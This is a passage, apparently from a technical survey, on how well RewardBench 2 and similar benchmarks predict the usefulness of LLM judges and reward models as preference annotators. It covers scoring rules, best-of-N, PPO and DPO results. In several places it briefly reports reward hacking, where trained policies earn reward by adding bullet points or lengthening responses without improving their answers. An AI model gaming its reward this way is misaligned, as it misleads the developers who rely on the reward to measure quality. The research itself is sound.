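- **Rating:** the judge sees one response at a time and rates it from 1 to 10. The response with the highest rating wins.

If the correct response shares the highest rating with one other response, the judge gets half a point. A three-way tie earns 0.33 points and a four-way tie earns 0.25. A judge that rates every response 8 therefore scores 25%, the same as guessing. Malik and colleagues found that such ties were common.

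For each judge, RewardBench 2 reports the better result from two methods. This gives judges a fair chance when nobody knows the best prompt, but the published score then measures the combination of model, prompt and extraction rule. Choosing the better result also adds a small upward bias. If the methods were equally good and their results had independent errors, each with a standard error of 1.1 points, the reported score would be about 0.6 points too high on average.

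The setup can affect the score much more than that. Qwen3-32B scored 73.1 as a prompted judge in tests by Melikidze and colleagues. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 82.3 for a system that uses the same model with rubrics derived from another dataset. The two evaluations may differ in other ways, but the 9-point gap is larger than any difference among the three judges that Melikidze and colleagues compared.

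Later papers also change the benchmark itself:

| Source | Treatment of Ties | How the judge answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Includes the gap between scores | Choosing or rating, whichever works better |
| *VERA* | Counts correct choices only | Choosing, averaged over four orders of the responses |
| *Beyond Rubrics* | Excluded | Choosing from shuffled responses, averaged over three runs |

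*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) also sets aside 100 questions from each of the other five domains to develop its evaluation instructions, and tests on the remaining 1,263. These choices are reasonable, but the resulting averages aren't comparable with the official ones. A judge that chooses a response without scoring the others can't be tested on the second part of Ties.

### From pairs to sets of four

Preference labelling usually involves two responses, so it helps to know what a best-of-4 score implies about pairs. To get a question right, the judge must prefer the correct response to each of the three incorrect ones. If it did so with probability p each time, and the three comparisons were independent, its accuracy would be:

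best-of-4 accuracy = p³

A judge that is right on 90% of pairs would then score 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%. By the same formula, a score of 50% corresponds to 79% accuracy on pairs.

The comparisons aren't independent, though, because all three involve the same correct response. If the judge overrates that response, it will probably get all three comparisons right, and if it underrates the response, it may get several wrong. For example, a judge that guesses at random gets half of its pairs right, so the formula predicts an accuracy of 12.5%, but its actual accuracy is 25%.

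To allow for this dependence in a simple model, suppose the errors in the judge's scores are normally distributed with the same variance and independent across responses. Suppose also that the three incorrect responses have equal true scores, and the correct response has a higher one.

| Accuracy on pairs | Best-of-4, if comparisons were independent | Best-of-4, with a shared correct response |
|---|---|---|
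| 50% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 59.3% | 20.9% | 34% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 61% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 78% |
| 95% | 85.7% | 88% |

The 59.3% row comes from a real judge in *CLM-as-a-Judge* that scored 59.3% on RewardBench 2 questions converted to pairs and 35.1% on the sets of four. The second score is close to the 34% the model predicts and far above the 20.9% expected if the comparisons were independent.

Differences in difficulty between questions add to the dependence. If a judge ranked every pair correctly on the easier half of the questions and 80% of pairs correctly on the other half, it would average 90% on pairs. Its best-of-4 accuracy would be 75.6%, even if the comparisons within each question were independent.

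A judge that is right on 90% of pairs can score anywhere from 70% to 90% on best-of-4, depending on how its errors are spread across questions. It scores 70% if it never makes two mistakes on the same question, and 90% if it gets all three pairs wrong whenever it makes a mistake. Conversely, a judge that scores 73% on best-of-4 could be right on anywhere from 73% to 91% of pairs. A developer who needs the pairwise accuracy should measure it on the same questions.

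### What the benchmark leaves out

#### Subjective preferences

Malik and colleagues chose questions for which some answers are objectively wrong, to avoid imposing one group's tastes. They also dropped subjective topics from the Safety domain. Preference datasets contain many prompts where people disagree about tone, length or style, and those are harder for judges.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a large preference dataset at Skywork AI. Their judges, working without human examples, agreed with human-verified labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. They estimated that about a quarter of the pairs in the dataset were subjective.

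#### Two good responses

Outside the Ties subset, every question contrasts a correct response with responses that fail in a definite way. Many pairs in a labelling project contain two acceptable answers, especially when the developer selects strong candidates, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a judge can tell which of two correct explanations is clearer. Ties comes closest, but there a judge does better by giving good answers similar scores.

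RewardBench 2 also omits the opposite case. Every response to a hard prompt may be wrong, and the annotator still has to decide which is least bad.

#### Responses from newer models

The responses come mainly from models released in 2024 or earlier, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Safety domain also uses older and weaker models, because the team needed examples of compliance and most of the recent models correctly refused the requests. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so their errors may be harder for a judge to spot.

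#### The developer's own prompts

Coding makes up about a third of the data that Liu and colleagues collected, but RewardBench 2 has no coding domain. Its mean also weights every domain equally, which is unlikely to match a real project. A developer can recalculate the mean with weights that reflect the planned prompts, but this doesn't help with a task that the benchmark never tests. A few hundred checked pairs from the project would be more informative for such a task.

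### How fine-tuned judges age

Singh and colleagues tested the last two gaps directly, using judges they had fine-tuned. They divided response models into a weak, mostly older group that solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems and a strong, mostly newer group that solved 42–50%. Each test pair contained one correct and one incorrect response from the same model, so the judge could not succeed by recognising the better model.

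In one study, three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters were each trained as judges with SFT, with DPO, and with a combination of the two, which gave nine judges. After training on weak models' responses, all nine were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on strong models' responses.

The strong models' mistakes might be harder for any judge to detect, so that drop alone doesn't prove that the judges were out of date. The team therefore trained new judges on the strong models' responses and gave them the same test. The new judges beat the old ones by 0.3 to 2.0 points with SFT and by 4.0 to 7.6 points with the other two methods. Only the training responses changed, so these gains are better evidence that old training data was part of the problem.

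Accuracy on older responses from weak models changed little when the data was updated, with the new judges scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the old ones. A developer can also continue training an existing judge. When the team did this with DPO, two of the three judges did about as well on strong models' responses as judges trained on those responses from the start.

New questions caused larger drops in accuracy. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were less accurate on questions they had never seen than on training-set questions paired with new responses, by up to 10.2 points. The 24-billion-parameter judge had the largest drops, so a bigger judge did not generalise better here.

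These results come from judges trained on a narrow set of questions and may not apply to a general model prompted to act as a judge. Still, they are a reason to retest a fine-tuned judge whenever the response models or prompts change. A RewardBench 2 score can't show the effect of such changes because the benchmark's questions and responses are fixed.

### Top scores in late 2026

The highest score with a full breakdown by domain is 86.5, from an experimental reward model that Liu and colleagues released. The table compares it with their main model and several judges.

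| Model | Type | Mean | Factuality | Precise IF | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, 40M version | Reward model | 86.5 | 87.9 | 67.8 | 83.1 | 97.3 | 99.2 | 83.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Reward model | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.2 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit 72B | Trained judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
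| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

The score of 86.5 may not be the current record. Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects published results, lists an accuracy of 92.1, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the test included Ties or used the official protocol. The prompted judges in the table date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models now available would perform.

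Focus and Safety contain half the questions, and the best reward models now score above 96% on both. Most of the remaining room for improvement is in Precise IF, Math and Ties, the three smallest and noisiest domains.

The prompted judges trail the reward models most on Focus, and training data may explain part of that gap. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter base, the best one trained on an earlier Skywork dataset scored 93.7 on Focus, and the best one trained on the Tülu 3 preference data scored 71.3. On Factuality, the Tülu data led to the higher score, 74.3 compared with 62.9. A high score in one domain can therefore reflect both general judging ability and training examples that suit that domain.

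### Reward models against a judge ensemble

Liu and colleagues also compared their reward models with an ensemble of all the judges that had helped label the training data. Each judge answered several times, and the team merged the answers within each model and then across models.

| Benchmark | Judge ensemble | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 40M version |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 83.2 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
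| RewardBench | 93.9 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| PPE Preference | 75.7 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| RMB | 82.6 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| RM-Bench | 89.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| PPE Correctness | 89.6 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| JudgeBench | 87.8 | 80.0 | 83.4 |

On RewardBench 2, the ensemble scores 0.9 points below the main 8-billion-parameter model, which is well within sampling error. It scores 3.3 points below the 40M version, a gap of about two standard errors if the two scores are independent.

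The ensemble leads on PPE Correctness and JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out whether an answer is right. The reward models lead on PPE Preference, which uses human votes, and on RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. RewardBench 2 includes some questions that require working out an answer and others where familiarity with a type of error helps, which may be why the two approaches get similar scores on it.

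The reward models' training labels came partly from people, who could use search engines and language models to check facts, and partly from judges that saw similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. The ensemble had no such help in this test. The comparison shows that a small model trained on such labels can match a group of much larger judges on RewardBench 2, at a fraction of the cost per response. It doesn't show that labels from the ensemble alone would have produced an equally good reward model.

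## How benchmark scores relate to downstream results

A benchmark saves a developer work only if its scores predict how well a model performs in actual use. Researchers check this by scoring many reward models on a benchmark, using each one to select responses or train a model, and correlating the benchmark scores with the downstream results. RewardBench 2 scores predict the results of best-of-N selection well but those of reinforcement learning poorly, except that very low scores suggest training will go badly. Nearly all of this evidence concerns reward models, so only part of it applies to judges that label preference data.

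### Best-of-N selection

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt from Tülu 3 8B SFT, had each reward model score them, and graded only the response it scored highest. The prompts came from seven tasks: GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval+ (programming), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), PopQA (factual questions), IFEval (precise instructions) and AlpacaEval 2 (general requests).

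The Pearson correlation between a reward model's mean RewardBench 2 score and its average over the seven tasks was 0.87. Among the benchmark's domains, Factuality correlated most strongly with the average. Math predicted GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+ especially well. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven tasks tests those skills directly. IFEval and PopQA were harder to predict than the other tasks and correlated less with them.

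The team deliberately chose a fairly weak generator. If 6 of 16 responses are correct, picking one at random succeeds 37.5% of the time, so a perfect reward model can add 62.5 points. It can add only 6 points if 15 of the 16 are correct, because random choice already succeeds 94% of the time. With stronger generators, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the team found that too many responses were correct for the choice to matter much. The correlation of 0.87 was therefore measured in a setting where reward models had plenty of room to improve results.

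Benchmarks can also predict best-of-N results with strong generators if the tasks are hard enough for those generators. *ToolRM* (2025) compared 11 reward models on FC-RewardBench, a test of software tool calls, and on best-of-32 selection with six generators of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The correlation between the two sets of results averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.94 across generators.

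A general benchmark may predict downstream results less well in a specialised field. In *PRMB* (2026), which covers counselling dialogues, the rank correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results was 0.63 (p ≈ 0.067). The paper's own counselling benchmark reached 0.70 (p ≈ 0.036), but the difference is too small to show that it predicts better. The best-of-N results measured how closely the selected responses resembled a counsellor's wording, which is a narrow test of quality.

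### Choosing between responses to one prompt

Developers often check a single judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over all prompts and responses. This can be misleading because the correlation can be high even when the judge can't choose between two responses to the same prompt. For example, suppose a judge gives 90 to every response to an easy prompt and 40 to every response to a hard one. Its scores will correlate well with quality if responses to the easy prompt are better on average.

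*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* measured this problem on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers. GPT-5 rated four responses to each prompt from 0 to 100. Its scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but the correlation among responses to the same prompt was only 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores.

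The paper measures the value of the judge's choices by their recovery:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of the best choices − quality of random choices)

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Ties were a large part of the problem, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs.

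On 7,000 pairs, asking the judge for direct comparisons cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. But when the judge had to choose among four responses, comparing every pair instead of rating each response separately lowered recovery from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts.

The results also depended heavily on how much the responses differed. When the test included a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the other four responses apart. Recovery was also high, at 86.7%, on 300 questions from RewardBench 2, where the incorrect responses have definite faults.

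### PPO training

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models for PPO. Every run started from Tülu 3 8B SFT and used prompts from the Tülu 3 preference data. For each reward model, they tried several hyperparameter settings and reported the best checkpoint's average score on nine tasks. On the same tasks, the starting policy averaged 54.1, and a DPO policy trained on the same preference data averaged 60.3.

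| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The nine matched reward models started from Tülu 3 models, and their training data included the Tülu 3 preference pairs. Their benchmark scores differed by 18.9 points, but the scores of the policies trained with them differed by only 1.2 points.

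As a control, the team trained three poor reward models on flipped preference labels. The reward models scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 on RewardBench 2, and the policies trained with them ended with downstream scores of 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. The 6.1 is far below the 25% expected from guessing because that reward model had learned to score bad responses above good ones.

The three models trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores, up to 72.9. The policies trained with them scored between 54.5 and 56.4, and the worst was hardly better than the starting policy.

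#### How the correlation depends on which models count

The published scores give very different correlations for different groups of reward models:

| Reward models included | Number | Correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPO results |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.72 |
| All except those trained on flipped labels | 14 | −0.72 |
| Matched models only | 9 | −0.25 |

The positive correlation in the first row depends entirely on the three poor models. Without them, the highest-scoring reward models tend to produce the worst policies, because the mismatched models scored well on the benchmark but did badly in PPO.

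The correlation of −0.25 among the nine matched models is too uncertain to show that better scores lead to worse policies, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.79 to 0.49. The PPO results also cover too narrow a range to rank the reward models reliably. Two of the nine had the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3, a gap two thirds as wide as the range for the whole group. Reporting the best checkpoint may also narrow the range, since it hides any decline later in training.

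Malik and colleagues conclude that PPO results level off once a reward model is reasonably good. For matched models, the benchmark can identify a broken reward model but can't rank the working ones.

#### Lineage and prompts

The team attributes the poor results of the other five reward models to two kinds of mismatch, the first of which is lineage. Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from the same pre-trained model, Llama 3.1 8B, but different groups did the later training. With the same data, learning rate and number of epochs, the Llama-based reward model scored 69.4 on the benchmark and led to a PPO result of 56.4. Two Tülu-based reward models scored lower on the benchmark (60.0 and 59.1) but led to higher PPO results (59.5 and 60.3).

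The other mismatch is between the prompts used to train the reward model and those used in PPO. A Tülu-based reward model trained only on Skywork data scored 65.6, and its policy scored 58.5. Adding the Tülu 3 preference data, with the same learning rate and number of epochs, raised the reward model's score to 67.9 and the policy's to 60.4. This effect was smaller than the effect of lineage.

Lowering the KL penalty didn't remove the lineage gap. But the study includes only one outside lineage, so the gap could reflect a general effect of lineage or something peculiar to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

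The cause of the gap is also unclear. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, but this probably doesn't explain it, because the three Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at picking from 16 responses by Tülu 3 8B SFT, the policy that PPO started from. The gap more likely comes from how PPO uses their scores or from the new kinds of response that the policy learns to produce.

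The same three reward models also outscored every matched model on RM-Bench and the original RewardBench, so the mismatch isn't specific to RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to take a high-scoring reward model's training data and settings and apply them to a model from the policy's own lineage, rather than use the high-scoring model itself.

A benchmark can still predict reinforcement learning results when it tests what the developer wants to improve. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also trained Tülu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models, but used a different algorithm (GRPO) and multilingual prompts. Scores on CARE, its own benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60% of the variance in the results, compared with less than 10% for M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench. The 17 reward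 models had various base models, so benchmark scores can predict results even when the reward models differ in lineage.

### Accuracy and reward variance

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance, and large differences between policies trained with equally accurate reward models. One explanation, from Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, is that accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are.

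For a given prompt, the reward variance is the variance of the rewards over the responses that the policy is likely to write. Suppose the policy writes each of four responses 25% of the time:

| Response | True quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Second | 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Third | 3 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Fourth | 4 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

A ranks all six pairs correctly. B reverses the first two responses, so it ranks five of the six correctly. The reward variance is 0.000125 for A and 0.1475 for B.

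If each response has its own logit, a policy gradient step changes that logit by the learning rate times:

probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward)

For the fourth response, this is 0.25 × (0.52 − 0.505) = 0.00375 with A and 0.25 × (1.00 − 0.45) = 0.1375 with B. After one step at a learning rate of 1, the probability of the fourth response rises from 25% to 25.1% with A and to 28.6% with B. Average true quality rises from 2.5 to 2.503 with A and to 2.60 with B, so the policy improves much faster with B, even though B is the less accurate reward model.

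Multiplying A's rewards by a constant would speed up training, and developers usually put rewards on a common scale. But the common scale doesn't help if A uses most of its range on responses that the policy almost never writes. For instance, A could give 0 to gibberish and about 0.5 to everything else.

Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. Other things being equal, the bound is proportional to the variance of rewards across the policy's responses, raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold. They also proved that the best reward model can differ between policies, because the same reward model may give widely varying rewards to one policy's likely responses and similar rewards to another's.

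They tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback prompts, with a high-quality reward model supplying the "true" reward. They trained five ordinary reward models on its labels and made a sixth by compressing the true rewards without changing their order. The sixth had 100% accuracy but the lowest variance, and the true reward rose much more slowly when Pythia was trained with it than with the less accurate reward models.

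Across the six reward models, the increase in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. For the first two epochs or so, training on an ordinary reward model worked better than training directly on the true reward.

Accuracy mattered more later in training, when policies trained with imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner and could get worse. In a second experiment, the least accurate of four public reward models had the highest variance. Training with it raised its own reward the most but did not produce the highest true reward.

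Unlike PPO, best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best response, however close together its scores are. This may be one reason benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than PPO results, although Malik and colleagues did not report reward variance for their PPO runs.

### Judges that supply rewards

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that explain their choice before giving a verdict in *R-Align*. They left out the Ties subset of RewardBench 2 and converted the rest into pairs. On these pairs, Qwen3-14B, a general model, scored 87.9%, and RRM-32B, a model trained for judging, scored 88.5%. A Qwen3-8B policy kept improving when trained with rewards from Qwen3-14B but collapsed when trained with rewards from RRM-32B.

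Gemini 3 Pro compared each judge's explanation with a reference explanation. RRM-32B's explanation didn't match the reference in 36.7% of its correct verdicts on RewardBench 2, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. A judge might, for example, prefer the right answer because it has bullet points. During reinforcement learning, the policy can then earn rewards by adding bullet points without improving the answer.

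Across the judges tested, accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of only 0.38 with the policy's results, while the share of verdicts with both the right choice and a matching reason had a correlation of 0.92. The correlation for accuracy is low largely because the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Among the six judges whose policies have published averages, which exclude RRM-32B, it is about 0.66. These correlations are imprecise with so few judges, but RRM-32B shows that a judge with a good benchmark score can still produce a policy that collapses.

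*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward mainly by writing longer responses, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The larger model also led to better results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Scores on the original RewardBench were a useful guide overall, but a reward model with a higher score did not always produce a better policy.

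### Reward models as annotators

In an older experiment that comes closer to preference labelling, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had nine reward models label the same responses and trained a separate DPO policy on each set of labels. They did this to validate Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark they introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* and the source of the PPE scores in earlier comparisons.

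They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model they were about to train. For each reward model, the highest-scoring response to a prompt became the chosen response. To pick the rejected response, they drew one rank at random for each prompt and used the response each reward model put at that rank. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the trained policies blind, casting 12,190 votes in six days.

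| Annotator | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| No further training | 1178 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Each score has a 95% confidence interval of about ±10 points. The 44-point gap between the best and worst annotators means that people would prefer the best annotator's policy to the worst's about 56% of the time. Four of the nine annotators produced policies that scored slightly below the starting model, although the differences were within the margin of error.

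The largest annotator led to the lowest score, and the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 did better than the 20-billion-parameter one. Size alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing among trained reward models, though the experiment doesn't show that small annotators are better, because these models also differ in other ways.

Frick and colleagues report that an annotator's accuracy on individual pairs with human votes was the best predictor of a policy's Arena score, with an overall correlation of 0.77. How well the annotator ranked 20 language models against each other had almost no predictive value. A reward model can get that ranking right by averaging over thousands of responses, whereas DPO learns from the label on each pair. An annotator's performance in its weakest categories predicted the results better than its average performance did.

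Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with downstream results. RewardBench 2 did not yet exist when the team picked popular reward models with high RewardBench scores, so the original benchmark had few real differences left to detect.

The correlation of 0.77 is uncertain. With nine annotators, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.22 to 0.95. The team also compared dozens of combinations of measures and prompt categories, which tends to make the best one look better than it is.

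### What carries over to an annotator

In best-of-N and PPO, the reward model scores the responses that developers use or train on, whereas an annotator only labels a dataset beforehand. None of the RewardBench 2 studies above had different judges label the same responses and then compared the resulting policies. A developer who picks an annotator by its RewardBench 2 score is therefore assuming that findings about reward models also apply to annotators, which is more likely for some findings than for others.

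An annotator also has to rank responses within a prompt, because a preference label is a choice between two responses to the same prompt. Distinguishing harder prompts from easier ones doesn't help with that choice. The warnings about ties and easy comparisons apply to annotators too.

The best-of-N correlation carries over in part to DPO training. Many pipelines also select the chosen response by picking the best of 16, but training depends on the rejected response too. Melikidze and colleagues compared nine selection rules, training a reward model and a DPO policy on the pairs from each. Across the nine rules, the correlation between the reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the policy's benchmark average is about −0.05. The pairs from the large and small Qwen3 models produced the best policy but the weakest reward model, and without them the correlation rises to 0.78.

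Training on those Qwen3 pairs also gave much worse results with IPO and SimPO, two algorithms related to DPO, than with DPO itself. So a good result with one training method is weak evidence that the same data will work well with another.

The finding that poor reward models damage PPO probably carries over to preference annotation, because the three poor models learned from flipped labels. This is the closest the PPO study comes to testing annotation. But the labels were flipped deliberately, so the result is little evidence about how to choose between two competent judges.

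Reward variance matters much less when the annotator produces hard labels. In the example above, A would label all six pairs correctly and B would get one wrong, so A is the better annotator even though reinforcement learning is slower with its rewards. The size of the gaps between scores matters again if the developer turns them into soft labels or discards pairs with small gaps. A reward model trained on the labels has its own variance, which the annotator's benchmark score doesn't measure.

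The penalty for a different lineage probably doesn't apply to annotators in the same way. A developer can use an annotator from another lineage to label the data, then train a reward model that starts from the policy's own lineage, as Malik and colleagues recommend. For example, GPT-4o labelled the Tülu 3 preference data, and the matched reward models learned from it. The mismatch in prompts is more likely to remain a problem, because a reward model learns only from the prompts in the labelled dataset.

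Reward hacking takes a different form when the dataset is finished before training, because the policy can't probe the annotator. A correct label is the same whether the annotator's reason for it was good or bad, so the mismatched explanations that Lai and colleagues found do no harm on correctly labeled pairs. But a judge that favors bullet points will mislabel pairs where the worse response has them. If most of its errors favor bullet points, a policy or reward model trained on the dataset can learn the same preference.

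Average accuracy can hide a judge's biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that judges differed in the features they preferred, and that three of the four it compared were biased towards longer responses while the fourth was not. It recommends measuring these biases and deciding which are acceptable for the intended use before choosing an annotator.

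## Training runs in which the annotator changes

The most direct way to compare annotators is to have each one label the same responses, then train the same starting model on each set of labels and test the resulting policies. When the annotators are all strong prompted judges, the policies score within a point of each other on average. Differences of 1 to 3 points appear when developers replace a judge with a reward model, change the judge's prompt, or use a weaker judge on a narrow task. The annotator with the higher benchmark score doesn't always produce the better policy.

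### Five judges for Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues ran this kind of comparison in 2024 to choose a judge for the Tülu 3 preference data. They sampled 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts with their responses, had five models label the responses, and trained a policy with DPO on each set of labels. The table shows the average score across 12 benchmarks and the separate scores for three of them.

| Judge | Average | MMLU (knowledge) | IFEval (precise instructions) | AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) |
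|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 64.8 | 60.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 64.8 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 64.6 | 59.9 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 64.4 | 60.1 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 64.3 | 58.2 | 18.6 |

The best and worst averages are 0.7 points apart. IFEval and AlpacaEval 2 account for more than half of the gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Without AlpacaEval 2, the range shrinks to 0.5 points and Llama 3.1 70B ties with GPT-4o mini.

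OpenAI has not published the sizes of its three models, so the two Llama judges are the only pair from one family with known sizes. Increasing the judge from 70 to 405 billion parameters raised the policy's average by 0.6 points, or about 0.2 points for each doubling in size. None of the five judges is a small open model, so the results can't be used to assess judges with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

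With one training run per judge, gaps this small are hard to separate from noise. Melikidze and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on one fixed dataset, using five random seeds. Across seeds, the average score on their four benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.3 points on a 100-point scale. Five policies trained on identical labels would then span about 0.7 points (2.33 × 0.3), which is the whole range in the table.

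An average over 12 benchmarks should be steadier than an average over four. When Lambert and colleagues repeated the SFT stage of their 8-billion-parameter model with five seeds, the averages ranged only from 59.8 to 60.1. So the gap between Llama 3.1 70B and the two best judges may be real, but the order of the other four is of little use to a developer. If the standard deviation across runs is 0.3 points, a developer needs about six training runs per annotator for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5 points.

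Small differences are what one would expect if strong judges usually agree. Suppose two judges pick the same winner on 85% of pairs, and one of them is right on 60% of the rest. Its dataset then has only 3 percentage points more correct labels than the other's:

0.15 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.03

The published table has no row for the SFT model, so it doesn't show what share of DPO's total gain depended on the choice of annotator. The final Tülu 3 datasets were also about 30 times larger than this test set. Lambert and colleagues picked GPT-4o partly because it was easy to use, cheap per request and fast in batches, which are reasonable grounds for choosing between judges whose labels work about equally well.

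### A weaker judge on summaries and dialogue

The gap between annotators was larger in *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study that used narrower tasks. The study compared labels from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and people on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, and labels from GPT-4o and people on HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. It trained a DPO policy on each set of labels and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare each policy's responses with those of the SFT model.

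| Source of the labels | Win rate on TL;DR | Win rate on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 56.4% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.2% | 49.2% |
| People | 60.2% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, with targeted human corrections | 62.4% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, with targeted human corrections | 62.3% | 58.1% |

On summaries, training on GPT-4o's labels gave a win rate 2.8 points higher than training on GPT-4o mini's, and within a point of the win rate from human labels. GPT-4o mini's labels were also less accurate, and reward models trained on the two sets of labels differed by 5.6 points in how often they agreed with human choices. The gap in win rates is only suggestive. With 1,000 test prompts, for example, its standard error would be about 2.2 points.

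On dialogue, GPT-4o's labels produced a policy no better than its starting model, while human labels raised the win rate to 55.7%. Label accuracy alone doesn't explain this. The reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels matched human preferences 78.8% of the time on summaries and 74.7% on dialogue, a difference of only 4 points, but the shortfall against human labels was 1.0 point on summaries and 6.5 on dialogue.

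#### Correcting the labels

The last two rows of the table come from a method that finds the judge's probable mistakes and spends human effort on them. It works in rounds:

1. Train a reward model on the judge's labels.
2. For each pair, subtract the reward of the rejected response from that of the chosen one, and sort the pairs by the result.
3. Keep the pairs with a large positive gap, because the reward model strongly agrees with their labels.
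4. Flip the labels of pairs with a large negative gap, and ask people to label pairs just above them in the ranking.
5. Train the next reward model on the kept pairs and the human labels, repeating the human ones so that they carry more weight.

The last reward model then relabels the whole dataset. People had to label only 6–7% of the pairs. After the corrections, it no longer mattered which judge supplied the first labels, since the two policies trained on summaries scored 62.3% and 62.4%.

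The human labels were essential to this. In a test on dialogue, the method raised the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds, but only to 75.7% without any human labels. Correcting the same number of randomly chosen pairs also improved the policy less, with win rates of 59.8% on summaries and 52.5% on dialogue when GPT-4o had supplied the first labels.

Policies trained on the corrected labels beat those trained entirely on human labels. Xu and colleagues attribute this to removing noisy and biased human labels. If that is right, a developer can gain more from checking a dataset's doubtful pairs than from switching to a somewhat stronger judge.

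### Reward models that label worse than their scores suggest

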